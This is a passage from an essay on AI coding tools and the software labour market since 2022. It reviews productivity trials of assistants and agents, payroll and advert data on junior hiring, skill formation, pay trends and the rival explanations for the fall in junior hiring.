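Reviewing other people's code takes experience, since the reviewer has to notice code that looks right but will fail later. Debugging used to take a lot of experience too, but coding agents can run a program, read the error message and try again, so they may take over much of that work. Maintenance includes routine updates, but it also requires knowing why an old system works the way it does, which sometimes only two or three people know.

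Many people outside programming can decide what to build. A hospital administrator may know better than any programmer what a booking system should do. Under the rule, if AI took over writing, debugging and reviewing code, programmers' pay would fall because they would have to compete with such people for the remaining work of deciding what to build. If AI took over the writing but reviewing still needed an experienced person, reviewers would be better paid.

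Employers could also split up the programming job, with one person describing the work to agents and another checking it. The rule would then apply to each new job separately. Atack and colleagues found that dividing up the work did more than powered machinery to deskill American crafts, so this is a real possibility.

### Who gained from coding assistants

The first trials tested AI coding assistants, which suggest or write code while a programmer directs each step. The best known was GitHub Copilot, which became generally available in June 2022. In a trial by Peng and colleagues, developers with Copilot took 55.8% less time to write a simple web server than those without it. The less experienced developers gained more, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), which reviews several of these trials.

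Cui and colleagues ran field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks. Most of the gain went to juniors, while seniors who knew their code well gained little or nothing. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that the effect also varied by company. Developers with Copilot made 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft, but only 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged.

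These early trials are a poor guide to how much time AI saves today, because the models have improved greatly since. On a benchmark that asks models to fix reported problems in real software projects, the best model of late 2023 solved 1.96%. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) reports that by May 2025 Claude Opus 4 solved more than 70% on a version of the benchmark that people had checked. The trials are still useful evidence on who gains from AI suggestions, and other work shows the same pattern. In customer support, AI raised productivity by about 15% on average and by 34% for novices.

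METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial with experts in the first half of 2025. In it, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they already knew. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (range of uncertainty 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

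These developers had little to learn from suggestions about their own projects, which may be why they did so much worse with AI than the juniors at Microsoft. But METR recruited no beginners, so the trial can't show whether AI would have helped beginners on the same work.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI saved the returning developers an estimated 18% of their time and the new ones 4%, but both estimates are too uncertain to rule out no gain. The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a saving of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten a lot. The difference is weak evidence that experienced developers can tell in advance where AI will help.

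METR no longer trusts this design. Some developers refused to take part because it meant doing half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and the true time saving was probably larger.

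### Trials and field studies of coding agents

Agents are harder to study because a developer can leave one working and do something else, so hours spent on a task are no longer a good measure of the work involved. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody had to give up AI, which avoids the earlier problem, but the result compares two models and doesn't estimate how much either helps compared with working without AI. It also gives little idea of whether beginners or experts gained more.

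*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), by three Microsoft employees, is the largest field study of agents. In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers Claude Code, made by Anthropic, and Copilot CLI, made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. The study followed engineers who were using an agent in the week of 5 January, and used the output of engineers who never tried either tool to estimate what the adopters would have done without one. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than this estimate, with a range of 14.5% to 33.7%. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October, which makes it less likely that the method itself produced the gain.

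The gain still has other possible explanations. The adopters chose to use the agents, and a team might have adopted them just as it started a busy project. Agents may also lead people to split the same work into more pull requests.

Mid-level engineers gained less from using an agent than either more junior engineers or more senior managers. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared weeks in which an engineer used an agent with weeks in which the same engineer did not, and found that mid-level engineers merged about 21% more at three days of use a week. Engineers in their first year at the company had an especially large gain, but they may still have been learning its code, even though the researchers left out anyone with less than six months there.

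Staff who answered an internal survey often thought agents suited experienced people better. One called them "an especially good fit for experienced, senior developers", who can break work into small pieces and check the results, and doubted that juniors could use them as well. This view could be right even if juniors show a larger rise in merged pull requests. A junior might merge many more because a senior colleague spends more time checking them, and the whole gain would appear in the junior's count.

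Agents also help people who write code as part of another job. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company gave Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted a coding agent. After six months, the recipients had started 14% more data projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. So far, the agents seem to have helped more with starting projects than with finishing them, though more papers could still follow, since six months is a short time to finish one.

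### Working in a language you do not know

Programmers usually specialise in a few languages, and knowing one that employers want and few people have learned can pay well. Quispe and Xu, who have both worked with GitHub, modelled and measured whether AI agents lower the barrier to working in other languages.

In their model, a developer takes on a project in an unfamiliar language only if its value is above some threshold. An assistant does little to lower the threshold, because she still has to read, correct and place each suggestion, and that takes knowledge of the language. An agent lowers it by doing part of the work itself. Leaving out a term for risk, the model gives:

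fall in threshold = share of work the agent does × (agent's output under her direction − her output alone) − cost of checking − cost of running the agent

When a programmer directs an AI agent, the agent's output is her general ability multiplied by the agent's competence. General ability here means being able to describe a task, break it down and check the result in any programming language.

Suppose an agent does 80% of a project in Rust, a language the developer has never used. She would produce 2 units of value working alone, and the agent would produce 10 under her direction. If checking its work costs 2 and running it costs 0.4, the net gain is 0.8 × (10 − 2) − 2.4 = 4. The threshold for starting a project falls by that amount, so she can take on projects that were not worth starting before. A developer with half her general ability would also produce 2 alone, but would get only 5 from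 the agent. If checking costs this developer 3, the net gain is 0.8 × (5 − 2) − 3.4 = −1, and the agent is not worth using.

Claude Code labels the code changes it helps to write, so Quispe and Xu could date each developer's first visible use of it on GitHub, where developers store and share code. They followed 5,346 developers over 28 months and compared early adopters with later ones. In the month of first use, developers worked in 2.5 more programming languages than the comparison predicted. Their earlier average was 0.9, which is low because it includes months with no public work. They also used 1.2 languages that were new to their record, about four times the usual rate. The increase in languages per month shrank to 1.2 a month later and 0.7 the month after that, and faded over the following year.

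Part of the increase of 2.5 languages is automatic, because the first change made with Claude Code is usually in some language and counts towards the total. But 1.6 of the extra languages remained when Quispe and Xu removed the language of that first change from the whole record, and 1.7 remained when they instead removed every change with Claude's label. A test that set the adoption dates a year too early found no effect.

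It is harder to know whether the agent or the project came first. Someone may install Claude Code because they have already decided to build something in Rust, and they might have managed without it. Quispe and Xu accept this objection and describe their results as associations. They also say that developers can now deliver work in new languages, which does not mean they have learned them.

Specialists started more new languages than generalists. This table gives the extra new languages in the month of first use:

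| Earlier activity on GitHub | Developers who had used few languages | Developers who had used more |
|---|---|---|
| More active | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Less active | 2.39 | 1.02 |

Less active developers also started using more new languages than active ones, though the model predicts that more able people gain more. More languages can count as new for someone with a short public record, so activity is a poor measure of ability here. The study therefore does not show whether beginners or experts gain more from agents.

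If the association is causal, knowing a particular programming language will probably lose some of its scarcity value. A firm that needs Rust could hire a good Python programmer with an agent, and by Autor and Thompson's rule the larger pool of candidates would hold down the pay of Rust specialists. The added candidates would still be programmers, though, as long as somebody has to check the code. Knowing the field still seems to matter when AI is available. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a Harvard study in which 78 workers used AI for tasks outside their expertise. They came up with ideas as well as the experts did, but those furthest from the field carried them out 13% less well.

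### Why agents may favour different people

A plausible reason why beginners gained more in the Copilot trials is that an assistant passes on things that experts already know. A good suggestion can help a beginner write code she would not have thought of, while an expert would have written much the same code without it.

An agent does a whole task, often one that a firm would have given to a beginner, while a person describes the task and checks the result. Quispe and Xu cite a model by Ide and Talamàs in which AI that can work on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable workers, while AI that can only assist benefits the least knowledgeable. An expert who can check code quickly can run several agents at once. A beginner who can't tell good code from bad gains much less and also has to compete with the agents for work.

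The evidence on how AI coding tools affect the value of programming skill is mixed. Microsoft's figures show junior developers gaining from agents, but the measure, merged pull requests, may not reflect the work of checking code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found in data from 718 firms that code review has become a bottleneck in companies that adopt agents, which suggests that the ability to check code is scarce.

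Developers' complaints are consistent with this. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from online discussions among programmers. One programmer described a team with six reviewers and 30 pull requests a day. Another had asked colleagues whether they knew what their own code did, and they did not. The researchers searched for discussions containing the phrase "AI slop", so they mostly heard from critics, and they collected the posts in September 2025, when agents were weaker.

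Experts keep their advantage only as long as code needs a person to check it. If agents become better than most programmers at finding faults in code, they will take over checking it as well as writing it, and expertise will matter mainly for problems that agents still get wrong.

### Whether programmers still learn

People have mostly learned to check code by writing it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how having AI do some of the writing affects learning. They gave 52 programmers tasks using a Python library that was new to them, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on debugging questions. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

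Some people in the AI group handed over the coding entirely and learned little. Others asked the assistant to explain things and scored much better. Shen and Tamkin did not assign these habits at random, so the people who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after a short session, so it doesn't measure how much anyone would have known after a year on the job. Still, the study tested learning directly and found a loss in the skill people need most to supervise AI.

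Baltes and colleagues quote a programmer who described a "Catch-22" in which using AI well takes experience that people used to get by working without it. Factory weavers learned to mind several looms on the job, and the mill lost some cloth while they learned. A firm with coding agents has less reason to accept similar losses to train beginners, because the agents can do the simple work.

Junior programmers may also have less reason to stay in the trade. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models careers in which people must do junior work before senior work. Suppose a junior earns 40 and a senior 60 without automation, and a machine can then do the junior's work for 36. Junior pay falls to 36, because no firm will pay more than the machine costs. Cheaper junior work makes seniors more productive, and in the model their pay rises to about 64.

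Total career pay is almost the same, but more of it comes late. If people value money earned in the second half of a career two thirds as much as money earned now, the later gain of 4.4 is worth only 2.9 to them, less than the 4 they lose early. Fewer people then start the career, so there are fewer experienced workers a generation later. Those who are already senior do well, because they were juniors when junior work still paid 40.

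In the model, large enough savings from the machine can outweigh this loss for the economy as a whole. Asriyan and colleagues tested the theory on industrial robots in the United States. Industries where robots took over mainly junior tasks had larger falls in employment, older workforces and a steeper rise in pay with age. Factory work is very different from programming, but the same could happen wherever beginners learn by doing tasks that a machine can do.

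### What faster work does not show about pay

Suppose a beginner completes 50 tasks a month and an expert 100, and a trial finds that AI raises the beginner's output by 40% and the expert's by 10%. They now complete 70 and 110, so the expert's lead falls from 100% to 57%. If pay follows output, the pay gap should narrow too. The trial can't show whether it would narrow because beginners earn more or because experts earn less. The answer depends on how much more software employers want and how many new people enter the trade now that a beginner can do more.

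A large gain in speed can even hurt the person who gets it. AI saves the most time on tasks where it does most of the work, and an employer may soon want someone cheaper for those tasks, or no one. The developers with Copilot wrote a web server in less than half the usual time, but an agent can now do that job alone.

Trials also usually give a tool to only some participants, so they can't show what employers will pay once everyone has it. The Lawrence mill cut its piece rate at that stage.

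It is also hard to say what the trials have measured. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used about five. Time saved tends to overstate the gain because, as METR (2026) warns, people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A programmer who builds a report in one hour instead of ten appears to save nine hours, but if she would never have spent ten hours on it, the report may be worth little more than one hour of her time.

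Asking people what AI is worth to them does not solve this. In a METR survey of May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered how badly the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed.

Nearly all of these trials studied people who already wrote code for a living, for a few hours or months. A similar trial of hand weavers would have shown that a good weaver was as productive in 1820 as in 1806, but it would have left out the newcomers who had helped to bring down pay.

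## Jobs and pay in software since 2022

Unlike the trials, payroll records and government surveys cover everyone employers hire, including newcomers, and what they earn. The American figures run to the middle of 2026 and so far show much more change in who gets hired than in pay.

### Developers and programmers in the official figures

The American government counts most people who write software in two occupations. Software developers work out what users need and design the software, and many also write it. Computer programmers mainly turn other people's designs into code. The two jobs overlap, but their counts have moved in opposite directions.

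The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,534,790 software developers in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives 1,687,890 for May 2025, an increase of 10%. The number of computer programmers fell 16% in one year, from 109,870 in May 2024 to 92,230 in May 2025. The 2024 figure comes from *Computer Programmers salary*, a page on a website that republishes official data. Each official figure combines three years of survey responses, so it tends to reflect changes late. A drop this large probably means that recent respondents reported far fewer programmers than earlier ones had.

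Most of the decline in the number of programmers came before AI could write useful code. FRED's *Employed full time*, a household survey series, shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000, 422,000 in 2022 and 352,000 in 2025. These numbers are much higher than the employers' count, presumably because people are more likely than employers to call their work programming. About four fifths of the decline had happened by 2022. It then sped up from about 2% a year to about 6%, though the series fluctuates and rose in 2025.

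The number of programmers has fallen while their median pay has risen slightly, from $98,670 in 2024 to $100,390 in 2025. By Autor and Thompson's rule, if AI had made programming easy, more people would be doing it for lower pay. A likely explanation for the fall in numbers and rise in pay is that employers have spent decades merging the coding job into the developer's job, and AI gives them one more reason to do so.

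The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 10% more developers by 2035 (*Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*), but expects openings for programmers only where someone has left (*Computer Programmers*). It attributes the growth in developers entirely to rising demand for software, in areas such as robotics and security. This explanation leaves out how much of the work AI might do, so the projection is weak evidence about the next ten years.

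### Young workers in the payroll records

These official counts do not separate workers by age. The most detailed evidence on age comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by three Stanford researchers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

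They ranked occupations by AI exposure, a score for how many of their tasks current AI can do or help with, and divided them into five groups. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service staff, while the least exposed includes cleaners and warehouse labourers.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 exposed jobs that young people held at the start, there were about 89 at the end, compared with about 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a gap of 19% because 89 is 19% below 110. Nearly half of that gap is growth that the exposed occupations missed, so it does not mean that 19% of young people's jobs disappeared.

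Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Employment rose by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed group, but these totals hardly show what happened to workers aged 22 to 25, who make up less than a tenth of the sample.

The researchers also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations directly with the least exposed fifth. The table gives the difference in job growth between the two, in percentage points:

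| Age | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −18 | −19 |
| 26–30 | −5 | −7 |
| 31–34 | −1 | −3 |
| 35–40 | 0 | −3 |
| 41–49 | +3 | +2 |
| 50 and over | −1 | −2 |

Only the two figures for the youngest group and the −7 for those aged 26 to 30 are clearly different from zero.

Software developers show the same pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the payroll figures every month, reports large declines among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines among the next-youngest group, and growth among older developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the fall for young developers at 20%.

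The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers have left their jobs less often since 2022, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. Victorian bootmaking changed in a similar way, as young men stopped entering the trade. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims by Hyman and colleagues, which found signs of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs.

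A cut in hiring would show up first among the youngest workers, even if firms weren't singling them out. Nobody stays between 22 and 25 for more than four years, so that group shrinks quickly unless firms keep hiring into it. People who were 25 in November 2022 were 28 or 29 by June 2026, so some of the smaller decline among workers in their late twenties may reflect people whom firms didn't hire when they were younger.

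The study's best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes estimates of how often people ask its model Claude to do a task for them and how often they work through the task with it. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 points lower in occupations where handing over tasks was more common by one standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations. With later usage data, the gap is about 8 points. The gap is smaller for older workers. Occupations where people more often worked through tasks with Claude showed no such decline, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in them. Interest rates or a glut of graduates would not obviously produce that pattern.

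### Reasons to doubt the 19%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their figures describe what happened and do not estimate AI's effect. They give several reasons for caution themselves.

The most serious one is education. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, so a general slump in graduate hiring would look like an effect of AI. When the researchers allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap for the youngest shrinks to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, a gap that could be due to chance. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect. AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, so having studied for a job may be what exposes someone to it. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

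The second reason is that the two kinds of occupation were already diverging before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs did well in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. Among the youngest workers, exposed jobs gained 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 or so points of that loss had cancelled the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 took exposed jobs below where they had started relative to the least exposed ones. The researchers argue that a return to normal would have stopped in late 2022. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the gap has widened since.

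The timing also counts against blaming AI for the whole decline. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares young workers who are more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, to exclude the effects of a firm's general troubles. Measured this way, the decline becomes clear only in 2024, and the researchers conclude that other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall. The best model of late 2023 solved about 2% of the problems on a test of real programming work, so AI could hardly have replaced many junior developers that year, though some firms may have stopped hiring because they expected it soon would. After the team improved its data in 2026, the within-firm estimates still pointed the same way but varied more with the choice of sample.

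National surveys show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations for young workers was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 points in ADP and 21 in the survey. At least half of American software developers work in those industries, so the ADP payroll figures are probably a better guide to software than to the whole economy.

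No survey can settle the question for young developers alone. The government's monthly household survey includes only 23 to 48 developers aged 22 to 25, so one person changing jobs can move the estimate by 2% to 4%.

ADP's clients also tend to be larger than the average firm, and the main sample leaves out firms that started after January 2021, so it would miss young developers who found work at new companies. The researchers got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample. They also suspect that new AI start-ups hire fewer and more senior people, in which case start-ups would not have made up for the jobs lost elsewhere.

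### Adverts for beginners and veterans

Job adverts show what employers are asking for. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, worked with the nonprofit Girls Who Code on *Computer Science Still Matters*, a report on women's careers in computing that draws on tens of millions of adverts. As Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut*, relates, its figures for software developers changed like this:

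| | Early 2022 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts asking for two years' experience or less | 19.3% | 14.1% |
| Adverts asking for ten years or more | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Median advertised pay, senior | $137,000 | $173,000 |
| Median advertised pay, entry level | about $95,000 | about $114,000 |

The share of adverts for beginners and the share for people with ten years' experience have almost swapped. Adverts for the experienced group already outnumbered those for beginners by early 2023, which is too early for AI to be the main cause, but the gap has widened every year since. The number of entry-level adverts has fallen by nearly 30% since ChatGPT's launch.

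Overall demand for developers has recovered. Tech Times UK reported in October 2026 that American software listings were up 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles. Beginners have missed out on this recovery, which makes it harder to blame their difficulties on a weak market alone.

Job adverts are weaker evidence than payrolls. AI has made adverts easier to write, and some employers post jobs they have little intention of filling. An employer may also ask for ten years' experience and hire someone with five. But the payroll records show the same shift among people who were hired.

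Shrinidhi Rao of the Burning Glass Institute, who worked on the report, called the fall in job adverts for beginners "definitely statistically significant" and attributed it to AI, because paralegals, marketing assistants and data scientists show the same pattern. Statistical significance means that the fall is unlikely to be a fluke of the sample, but it doesn't show the cause. The similar pattern in other occupations is a better argument because it counts against explanations that apply only to technology firms, though a slump in graduate hiring would also affect paralegals and marketing assistants.

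### Other explanations for the fall in junior hiring

Technology firms hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and then cut back, and Lichtenberg notes that some executives have found it easier to cite AI than to admit that they over-hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether over-hiring explained the gap for young workers in exposed jobs. The gap hardly changed when they left out computer occupations, and it fell only from 19 points to 17 when they left out technology firms. Young workers in other exposed jobs have therefore fallen behind too, which over-hiring by technology companies can't explain.

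But the test is weak evidence about programmers because it leaves them out. AI may have reduced employment among young accountants and customer service staff while over-hiring led to the fall among young developers. The researchers themselves wrote in February 2026 that the steep fall in young developers' employment had various causes. The best evidence against over-hiring as the main cause is that the decline has continued. A firm that hired too many people in 2021 should have worked through the surplus by 2026, especially once it was advertising for senior staff again.

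Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made borrowing more expensive for companies that were spending more than they earned. The researchers used estimates of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates and found that jobs exposed to AI respond less than average. Construction, for example, responds strongly but has little exposure to AI. Allowing for this left the 18-point gap unchanged. However, the estimates use data from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss how much software start-ups depend on low interest rates. Rates have since levelled off and come down while the gap has kept growing, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, which also suggests that interest rates are not the main cause.

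The American tax code also changed in 2022. Firms had been able to deduct the cost of developing software in the year they spent the money, but now had to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States. A start-up that had $1 million of income and spent it all on developers' salaries had no profit to tax under the old rule. Under the new one it could deduct only a tenth of the salaries in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 that it had already spent. This gave firms a strong reason to hire fewer developers, and it may have mattered a good deal in 2023 and 2024. But the rule applied to senior salaries as much as to junior ones, and the number of older developers grew. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025, and a year later young workers in exposed jobs had fallen further behind. Firms may need more than a year to respond, so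 the tax rule could still have contributed to the earlier fall.

A rise in the number of computer science graduates would explain why many of them cannot find work, but not why fewer young people have jobs as developers. Extra applicants normally bring starting pay down and let firms hire more, whereas advertised entry-level pay rose by 20% between 2022 and 2026 while entry-level hiring fell. A decline in graduates' preparation after the pandemic school closures fits these figures better. It can't be the whole explanation, because in the Stanford results, jobs exposed to AI that need no degree also lost young workers.

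Remote work is the hardest rival explanation to rule out for software. Firms find it difficult to train beginners they never meet, and a job that someone can do from home can also go to someone in another country. Lambert and Schindler's 2026 study of online career profiles and job adverts found that the link between AI exposure and falling junior hiring shrinks a lot after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with payroll data and still found a link. Their gap of 18 points fell to 15 when they allowed for remote work, and the pattern also appeared in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller. They take this as a sign that offshoring is not the only cause. But the evidence from jobs that can't be done from home leaves out developers, nearly all of whom can work from anywhere.

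Firms have also hired and dismissed few people since 2022, which hurts people looking for a first job more than people who have one. Jobs exposed to AI usually need a degree, so most newcomers to them are at least 22, and a hiring freeze mainly affects the 22–25 group. But the researchers found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that need no degree, so the age at which people start work can't account for it.

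Employment of the young workers most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and it fell least in the states where they use it least. AI may explain this pattern, but so may earlier over-hiring, because the states with the heaviest use probably include those with the most software firms, where over-hiring had also been greatest.

Evidence from other countries would help separate the effect of AI from that of the American tax rule, since they have the same tools without the rule. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found small effects in Denmark. The study appeared before coding agents were in wide use, and a small average effect can hide a larger one on beginners, as it does in the American payrolls.

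The evidence suggests that AI has probably caused part of the fall in junior hiring since 2024, but probably not most of the fall before then. Its share of the fall among developers is unknown, because the Stanford team's strongest tests cover AI-exposed occupations in general and the other explanations fit developers best.

### Pay

Hand weavers' weekly earnings fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, while the number of weavers grew by nearly a third. In software, employment fell first among the youngest workers, and pay has changed little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries grew at nearly the same rate in jobs more and less exposed to AI, at every age. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real pay rose slightly less in exposed jobs. Young people starting a new job earned about the same whatever their exposure.

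Salaries may be slow to fall. If so, starting pay would probably fall first, because new hires have no existing salary to cut, but it has not fallen. This is only weak evidence that pay is safe, because employers seem reluctant to lower pay even for new hires. AI may also have pushed pay both up and down, by taking over some easy tasks and some hard ones, with the two effects roughly cancelling out. The payroll figures cover only base salary, so they would not show cuts to bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income.

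Young developers are a partial exception. After ChatGPT's release, their base pay grew somewhat faster than older developers', although the difference has since narrowed. This need not mean that anyone got a rise. If a firm has five young developers on $80,000 and five on $120,000, their average salary is $100,000. If three of the lower-paid developers leave and the firm does not replace them, the average goes up to about $109,000, even though nobody's salary has changed.

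The official figures show the same thing on a larger scale. This table gives annual wages for all American software developers:

| | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid tenth earned less than | $71,280 | $82,460 | +16% |
| Median | $127,260 | $135,980 | +7% |
| Highest-paid tenth earned more than | $198,100 | $214,670 | +8% |
| Mean | $132,930 | $148,100 | +11% |

Wages rose fastest at the bottom of the pay scale, as would happen if firms were hiring fewer beginners. Consumer prices rose about 10% in the same three years, so the median developer's real wage fell by about 3%. Over the same period the average wage of all American workers rose 13%, from $61,900 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022*, 2023) to $69,770. Developers still earn more than twice the average, but their lead has stopped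 growing.

Since 2022, the number of developers has grown while their real pay has fallen, which superficially resembles what happened to the weavers. But the fall is very small, and some of it would probably have happened anyway because 2022 was the peak of a hiring boom. The wage data also end in May 2025, before most firms had begun to use coding agents.

Data on advertised pay are more recent and show a widening gap between senior and beginner developers. Adverts for senior developers offered 44% more than those for beginners in early 2022 and 52% more by early 2026. Part of the rise in advertised pay at both levels may come from a change in which employers publish salaries, because California and Washington, where employers pay well, began to require it in 2023. That change should not affect the latest movement in entry-level advertised pay, which peaked at around $118,000 in late 2025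 and has since fallen by about 3%. If beginners' pay keeps falling, its decline will have begun about three years after the decline in their jobs.

The fixed price that some freelancers charge per job is the closest equivalent in software to a weaver's piece rate. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a website that takes 20 hours, or $50 an hour. With an agent the same site takes 8 hours, and competitors soon bring the price down to $400. The freelancer still earns $50 an hour but now needs two and a half times as many clients to fill the week. A freelancer who finds fewer earns less, much as the weavers did when merchants cut the rate and could not sell the extra cloth. The official wage survey leaves out the self-employed and the payroll records cover only employees, so freelance rates could already have fallen without the drop showing up in either.

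## Whether cheaper code creates more work for programmers

Cheaper cloth kept American cotton mills hiring through the nineteenth century, even though each weaver produced far more. Optimists about programming expect a similar result if AI makes code cheaper to write. They expect firms to produce more software, customers to buy it, and firms to need more programmers as a result. So far, the gains have been smaller at each step than at the one before.

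### From code to finished software

Chen and Stratton measured the first step inside firms. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, and cover about 300 million events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include changes to code, progress on tasks, and meetings. Firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted it with changes at firms that had not yet.

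| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

For assistants, only the rise in commits is clearly different from zero. For agents, all three are.

Finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and projects that teams completed, and found small increases that could be due to chance. For agents, they can rule out an increase of more than 12%. A move to larger tasks could have hidden a gain, so they used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. The extra code was delayed in review, which took longer after firms adopted agents. More changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026)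 describes a November revision that extends the data to August 2026 and still points to review as the bottleneck.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that gains shrank in a similar way among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared developers who started using an AI tool with similar developers a year earlier. Together, the tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, increased commits by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases (versions of a program published for others to use) by only 30%.

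In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human work. They fitted it to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. In a simple form, the rule is:

gain at the next stage = (0.75 × gain⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

A gain of 2 means output has doubled. The previous stage's output has a weight of 0.75 and human work 0.25. The power of −3 comes from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage.

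Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the rule five times gives predicted multipliers of 1.55 for files changed, 1.30 for commits, 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for projects and 1.09 for releases. The measured multiplier for releases was 1.10. Under this rule, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9%, because people would still do the later work at their old speed. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and its good fit to a handful of points is weak evidence for it. But the measured multiplier falls from 3.28 for lines of code to 1.10 for releases whether or not the model is right.

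The two studies differ on how much finished work increased. A developer with a small public project may be able to publish a new version without waiting for anyone, but a firm's engineers usually need a colleague's approval. Chen and Stratton also averaged over whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools. Their figure is probably the better guide to large employers, at least for the tools of early 2026.

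### Whether customers want more software

The effect on programmers' work depends partly on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are optimistic in their June 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They call software highly "price elastic" and point out that modern cars run on about a hundred million lines of code. They argue that people can eat only so much food, but that demand for software is far from its limit.

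They give no estimate of the elasticity, and the growth they describe is weak evidence of it because software also spread as computers became cheaper and incomes rose. Chen and Stratton, and Demirer and colleagues, measure developers' software output but not how its price changed.

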